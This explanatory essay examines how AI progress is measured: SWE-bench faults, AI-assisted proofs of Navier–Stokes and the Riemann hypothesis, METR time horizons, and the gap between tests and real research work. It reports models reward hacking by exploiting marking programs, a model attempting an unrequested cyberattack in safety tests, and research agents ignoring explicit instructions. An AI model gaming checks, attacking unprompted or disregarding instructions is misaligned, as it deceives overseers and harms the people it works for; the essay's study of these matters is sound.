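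OpenAI stopped using its 500-task version of SWE-bench in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score far above 84 per cent is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have passed faulty tests by remembering the original programmers' fixes.

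Many scores come from the companies that sell the models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, which did not yet include Tier 4. It later emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was a different version, used less computing power per question and was tested on a different set of problems. But the announcement would have led buyers to expect more than twice the score that Epoch measured.

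In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model carried out an attack through software its targets relied on in 29 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, so the figures reflect both how readily each model attempts one and how able it is to succeed.

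### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In the year to September 2026, AI systems contributed substantially to solving dozens of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. Two much more famous results followed, both answering Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems, and mathematicians had previously solved only one.

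Both proofs have been written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Lean does not check that the theorem in the file matches the famous problem, so people have to check that separately.

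The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest into a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid's total energy stays finite.

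Proving any one of four statements solves the official problem. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force always moves smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a repeating pattern. C and D are that the motion can break down, and they allow an outside force. OpenAI proved C and D, which meets the official terms but does not refute A or B, so a fluid with no outside force might still always move smoothly. This may be why mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question, as Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports.

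The logic is in much less doubt. GPT-6 Astra produced and checked the Lean version of the proof in 17 hours, and OpenAI published it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seem to agree the proof is correct. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had also run the proof through checkers they built themselves.

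About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, using a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI describes its researchers as managers of the search and does not mention any mathematical idea that came from its staff. The researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. One group solved an easier problem, showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without an outside force. The researchers then passed that solution to the other agents, moved agents from the remaining Millennium problems, and used another AI tool to share the best ideas between groups.

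Human ideas may have helped in another way. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. They had already proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. OpenAI began its search after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen, and Buckmaster suspects that it knew more about their approach than it admits. OpenAI denies seeing their work and says the proofs differ significantly, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The rumours themselves were also useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares them to rumours of a software flaw, which can be enough for someone with AI agents to find it.

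OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. Willison estimates that the whole effort cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices, and NPR estimates that the Navier–Stokes part cost $6 million to $10 million. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

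The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis holds that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, have a real part of 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional proof.

The evidence that this proof is correct is unusually strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks:

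- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described such a statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody wrote it to suit Alpöge's argument.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.
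- Several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked more than that, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and confirmed that the main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms and include a generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every L-function. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules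 date from "a pre-AI era".

Alpöge contributed more to the mathematics than OpenAI's researchers seem to have done. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques does not work for whole numbers, and he says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, likens the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

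The theorems are much better established than the accounts of who had which idea, which no proof checker can confirm. This account of the division of labour comes from an Anthropic employee, who announced the result the week the company floated on the stock market and used a version of Claude that the public cannot test. The same caution applies to OpenAI's description of its agents.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and Lean cannot assess an explanation. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof, and Gómez-Serrano said the paper was "not written for humans". The models had done best at the part of mathematics that a machine can check. But human experts have explained at least one AI proof, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved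 the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Human mathematicians were close behind AI on both problems, or possibly level with it. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and saw no major gaps. Mathematicians are still checking the 900-page draft. If it holds up, people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and AI's clearest advantage was speed, since Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks.

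## The length of tasks AI can complete

It is hard to tell from a score of 98 per cent on a mathematics test what work a model could take over from a person. METR's time horizon is meant to make this easier. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of almost five hours. The AI Futures Project called the test "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI, but Nathan Witkin, who quotes this in *Against the METR graph*, thinks it shows almost nothing about whether such AI is coming.

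A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five stages:

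1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with instructions and a program that marks the result.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours.
3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
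4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is where it crosses 80.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), how long a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR's explanation is that agents usually have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

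The curve is a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch uses for its index, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom. It can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the model's 50 per cent horizon and β the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other level of success:

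t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR fits h and β to each model's results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the estimates.

### From five hours to seven seconds

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two numbers fix the whole curve. At 80 per cent, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so:

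β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

With this slope, each doubling of task length makes the odds of failure one and a half times as high. The formula then gives a length for every level of success:

| Chance of success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

Nobody has measured the figure in the last row, which, taken literally, means that the model is 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person seven seconds or less. METR's tasks include some that take people a few seconds, but the original set had only 66 of its shortest kind. If one of those 66 were faulty, that alone would produce a failure rate of 1.5 per cent, above the 1 per cent allowed. METR cites this problem, and the number of very short tasks it would have to design, as reasons for not publishing a 99 per cent horizon.

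The seven-second figure also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a different curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If that curve passes through the same 50 per cent point, the 99 per cent horizon is about four minutes instead of seven seconds, and the 80 per cent horizon is 93 minutes instead of 27.

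Even the 80 per cent figure is uncertain. METR (2026) took the results of Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A logistic curve allows for almost no failures on trivial tasks, so a few of them make the whole fitted curve flatter. In the same analysis, curves that shared one slope across all models predicted unseen results best. Differences between models' slopes are therefore probably mostly noise, which would add noise to any comparison of their 80 per cent horizons.

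METR expects the horizon at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 per cent trends are so alike. If so, demanding more reliability delays a given milestone without changing the rate of progress. The gap between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes is about 3.4 doublings, which would take about 15 months at the rate METR estimates for the period since 2023, one doubling every 131 days.

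The 50 per cent figure is an average over tasks that a model solves with very different reliability, so a second try at a failed task works less often than the figure suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent.

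### The series since 2019

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

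Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table's figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from this release.

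In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had penalised steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results falls to 50 per cent success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of older models less. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

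By then the suite was close to its limit. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) raised that limit in November with a new set of tasks called TH2. Some are more open-ended than the old tasks, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than anything in the old suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The new doubling time is about 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase every year. The harder tasks have so far shown no slowdown, at least on work that a program can mark.

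### Why the doubling time depends on the start date

METR's doubling times have ranged from three months to seven, mostly because they cover different periods:

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, plotted against release date. Because the points bend upwards, a line that starts in 2024 gives a shorter doubling time than one that starts in 2019, which includes the slower years. The horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about every five between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, over nine months of 2025, it doubled in less than four months.

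Small differences in the doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the horizon would reach 19 hours in a year at the pace since 2019, and 93 hours at the pace since 2024.

One good reason to start in 2024 is that the speed-up Epoch AI found coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, so the older points may describe a method that companies have since improved on. But a short period contains few models, and choosing the start after seeing where the line gets steep tends to bias the estimate toward fast growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

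The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. This made growth since 2023 look considerably faster, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The most defensible estimate of the recent doubling time is about four months. It fits both the estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023, which has a published interval of 107 to 161 days, and November's estimate of 3.6 months on new tasks. The 89-day estimate is weaker because it covers the shortest period and uses horizons that METR later revised downwards.

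### Few long tasks, and guesses about how long they take

The original suite had very few of the tasks that mattered most for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 in the relevant range, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. AI companies train their models for these kinds of work, and one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's measured horizon considerably, even without any cheating.

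Time Horizon 1.1 helped only for a while. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks in it that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left too few failures to locate its limit precisely, so its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy," in a remark quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

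METR also tested whether published tasks had inflated its results. About 15 per cent of the suite is public, and removing those tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, though the change is small for most models. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at the few optimisation problems among them. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean that a handful of tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon.

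METR accepts the general criticism and regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. It publishes wide intervals around its estimates and has twice added longer tasks. This uncertainty weakens sceptics' claims as much as enthusiasts', because the true horizon could just as well be above the central estimate as below it.

The task lengths are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that should take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five. Researchers estimated the rest, sometimes with an expert's help. After comparing such estimates with real times for tasks that had both, METR judged that 80 per cent of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest listed times are probably too high more often than not, because an overestimate can put a task among the longest. This inflates the 50 per cent horizons of the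 best models.

METR tried two corrections. The first capped every task length at eight hours, which reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. For the second, METR added random errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, though METR considers the true effect very uncertain. If horizons double every four months, a cut of that size equals less than three months of progress. The second correction also makes the recent rise look less steep, because it barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

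### Newcomers, tidy tasks and cheating

The people METR times are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they have never seen the task before. An employee who knows a program well may fix it in a fraction of the time a newcomer needs. METR agrees that its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert employee would take, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. It defends the comparison on the grounds that the model starts without context too. This makes the comparison fair, but an eight-hour horizon is still well short of a day's work by someone who knows the job. If the advantage of familiarity stays constant, it lowers the whole trend without changing the doubling time. Witkin separately objects that the people timed are too few and too unrepresentative to set a standard for humans in general.

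His main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. He takes much of his list of reasons from Kwa and colleagues, who wrote that a program scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or involve scarce resources. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. This reply is much better support for METR's estimate of how fast horizons are growing than for its estimate of how long they are. Nguyen and Fithian also cite research on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of whether AI succeeded,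 so the measure may not make sense for some jobs. The next section covers METR's own tests of judgment and Ramez Naam's comparison, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, with work inside OpenAI and Google.

A model can also pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the marking program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review and rescore if necessary. It also removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to cheat on. The measured horizon still depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of one length, solves 40 honestly and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if those attempts are excluded. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, going from 40 to 60 per cent quadruples the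 horizon. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and considered none of them robust.

### Whether an hour always means the same

A straight line on METR's chart suggests steady progress only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used.

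This weakens the evidence from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, at the end of 2024, had one of about 40 minutes, so most of that apparent tenfold gain came in the range where longer tasks were barely harder. The same objection doesn't apply to the rise from one hour to twelve since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, the results almost matched METR's chart. But they warn against assuming that difficulty will keep rising steadily on much longer tasks, like those METR added a month later.

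Some very long tasks may really be collections of shorter ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at once. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that a month-long software project is often also a set of shorter jobs that a team can divide. If that were true of all long projects, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size, with some managing the others. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

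## Why tests may overstate what AI does at work

The tasks in METR's original suite came with instructions and a program that scored the result. A research engineer often has neither. Her manager's request may be vague, the right answer may depend on an earlier team decision, and her colleagues may disagree about whether she has finished. Critics of the superintelligence scenario argue that AI does much better on tidy tasks than on messy ones, so test scores exaggerate how much real work it can take over. If they are right, the dates in forecasts based on those scores are too early. The size of the error depends largely on whether the gap between tests and work stays the same or grows.

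### What a test leaves out

Lee points out that a task at work often depends on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, and the goal changes as the work goes on.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks, removed information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context, and ran agents on the altered tasks to find out which omissions mattered. An agent could ask a simulated user for the missing information, but because questions interrupt people at work, it had to judge whether asking was worthwhile as well as notice the gap. Leading models differed widely in how well they recovered. They differed most in how good their questions were, how often they asked needlessly and how often they misread the reply. A model could score perfectly on the original tasks and still handle missing information badly.

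The problem extends beyond software. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 studies of AI in medicine. Nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5 per cent used real clinical data. In the sciences, leading models beat human chemists on average at answering chemistry questions, but scored below 20 per cent at replicating whole astrophysics papers. Those scores are from early 2026 or before and are probably out of date, but they show that models can do much better at answering science questions than at doing research.

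### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates had generally risen since January, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

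A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, gives estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary greatly by kind of work. The Russian technology site iXBT gives two that OpenAI's summary leaves out, for technical questions and for training environments, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

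| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Broader categories show the same pattern, with agents better at watching and explaining than at building. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis and 43 per cent of work on research infrastructure between August and October. Part of the difference may be due to task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing a system. But software is supposed to be AI's strongest field, and a 25 per cent success rate on one important kind of software work is much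 lower than the benchmarks would suggest.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses both companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures caused by broken tools.

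Naam compares these times with what the tests imply. Among models that METR has measured, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with every rise of roughly five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extrapolating that trend gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots the companies' times by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, but the longest 80 per cent horizon Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Much of the rest may arise because METR times people who are new to each task. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to three or four times, which is about two doublings, or roughly eight months of progress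 at one doubling every four months. Without adjusting for expertise, the gap is just over five doublings, or about 21 months.

A gap that stays the same size would therefore delay the scenario by roughly eight months to two years. A sceptic who expects superintelligence decades from now needs the gap to keep growing, and Naam argues that it is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts.

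### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's two length groups are enough for a rough check, using the logistic curve from the previous section. Let 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the groups. These are their geometric midpoints, and one is double the other. The odds of success are p/(1 − p):

- In March the odds were 0.23/0.77 = 0.30 for the shorter tasks and 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 for the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, which means a slope β of 1.0.
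- In October they were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. Doubling the length now cut the odds by only 37 per cent, and β had fallen to 0.66.

Each pair of points fixes a curve, and each curve gives a horizon at any level of success:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

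The 50 per cent horizon doubled in about five months. The rise looks faster if the slope relating success to task length is held at its October value. The odds of success on the longer tasks grew 3.6 times, and on October's slope, making tasks seven times shorter would raise the odds by the same amount. That is equivalent to 2.8 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every two and a half months. METR's recent estimates of about four months fall between the two figures. At lengths of a few hours, agents at OpenAI therefore seem to be improving about as fast on real work as on tests.

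The 80 per cent horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam, while the 50 per cent horizon grew exponentially. Both can be true because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks that they used to fail, but the curve implies that they still fail a fair number of short ones.

The plateau is the less certain of the two. Sixteen minutes is far shorter than any task in either group, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a range these four numbers don't cover. If rounding has shifted each of OpenAI's percentages by up to half a point, the 80 per cent horizon could have fallen from 17 minutes to 13 or risen from 9 to 20. Naam used OpenAI's monthly figures, which are a better basis, but June to October is a short period for projecting a trend.

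Some requests also fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose that 15 per cent of requests are impossible, whatever their size, because the researcher left something out or a tool was broken. Among the remaining requests, the same arithmetic puts the 80 per cent horizon at 17 minutes in March and 34 in October. A constant share of impossible requests can therefore hide a doubling of the horizon. If that share rose above 20 per cent, no agent could achieve 80 per cent success overall, however capable it was. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, and he reports that his conclusions barely change across the plausible range of values.

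Errors in the classifier's time estimates would also flatten the curve. If the classifier labels a three-hour job as a ten-minute one, the agent will probably fail it, and that failure will make agents look less reliable on short tasks than they are.

Changes in the mix of tasks could bias the trend in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of the hardest coding tasks, and monitoring grew from a quarter of the work to half, with the hardest coding tasks making up the rest, overall success would rise from 38.5 to 52 per cent without any better model. But OpenAI had found in September that researchers were delegating longer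 and higher-level work over time, which would lower success rates. Agent work per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, so the later tasks are not the same sample as the earlier ones.

OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so joining their figures into one series would be a mistake. The September charts left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and those probably include much of the open-ended work.

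How much the 80 per cent line matters depends on how a company uses its agents. An agent that does several tasks in a row unchecked has to be highly reliable on each one, but a researcher who checks each result can use a much less reliable agent. Suppose a task would take her three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 30 minutes, and she does the whole job herself if the agent failed. The agent saves her 11 minutes on average at 23 per cent success and 53 minutes at 46 per cent. If checking takes an hour and a half, though, she loses time even at 46 per cent. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct, so this is a real danger. Agents are therefore most useful where errors are easy to see, and the rise from 23 to 46 per cent could make a large difference there and almost none elsewhere.

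### Work that needs judgment

In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues included several research tasks that have no clear pass or fail. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The number of useful designs stayed at zero, so counting them would not have shown this improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for judgment, so forecasters who assume that it improves as fast as coding are guessing.

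The ability to judge other people's ideas is slightly easier to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and kept 92 pairs for which the researchers felt strongly about which proposal was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for a coin toss. The sample is so small that the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can share a mistaken preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

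A fuller test came in July 2026 from Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton, working with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains their method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two unpublished AI papers and asked the authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use to answer the same questions. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the people who reviewed the results had spent months on the problem.

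The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and managed all the engineering themselves. The original authors rejected both papers without hesitation. Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why:

- The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data.
- They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course again.
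- When an AI reviewer pointed out problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, they added caveats to the paper and did not fix the research.
- They stopped with less than half of the budget for model use spent and hours still left.
- They ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on the paper's length.

Poor budgeting and missed instructions look like faults developers could fix fairly soon with more training or better software around the model. Abandoning a good idea because of a bad experiment is more serious, because much of a human researcher's value lies in knowing when not to do that. The study covers only two papers, and its reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had six days for questions that took people months, and the study doesn't show what a human newcomer would have achieved in the same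 time. However, the behaviour recorded in the logs doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste.

Another METR experiment suggests that automatic marking alone does not make research easy for AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and entries are scored by time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 on each further 1 per cent, so $10,000 of human effort would cut the time by about 4 per cent.

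The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI-generated ideas could be added to the project, although many were not very original. Most of the human effort had gone into ideas that failed. Further gains are hard to find because the volunteers had already made the easy ones. But leading AI companies are in a similar position, and an automated researcher would have to find improvements that their own staff had missed.

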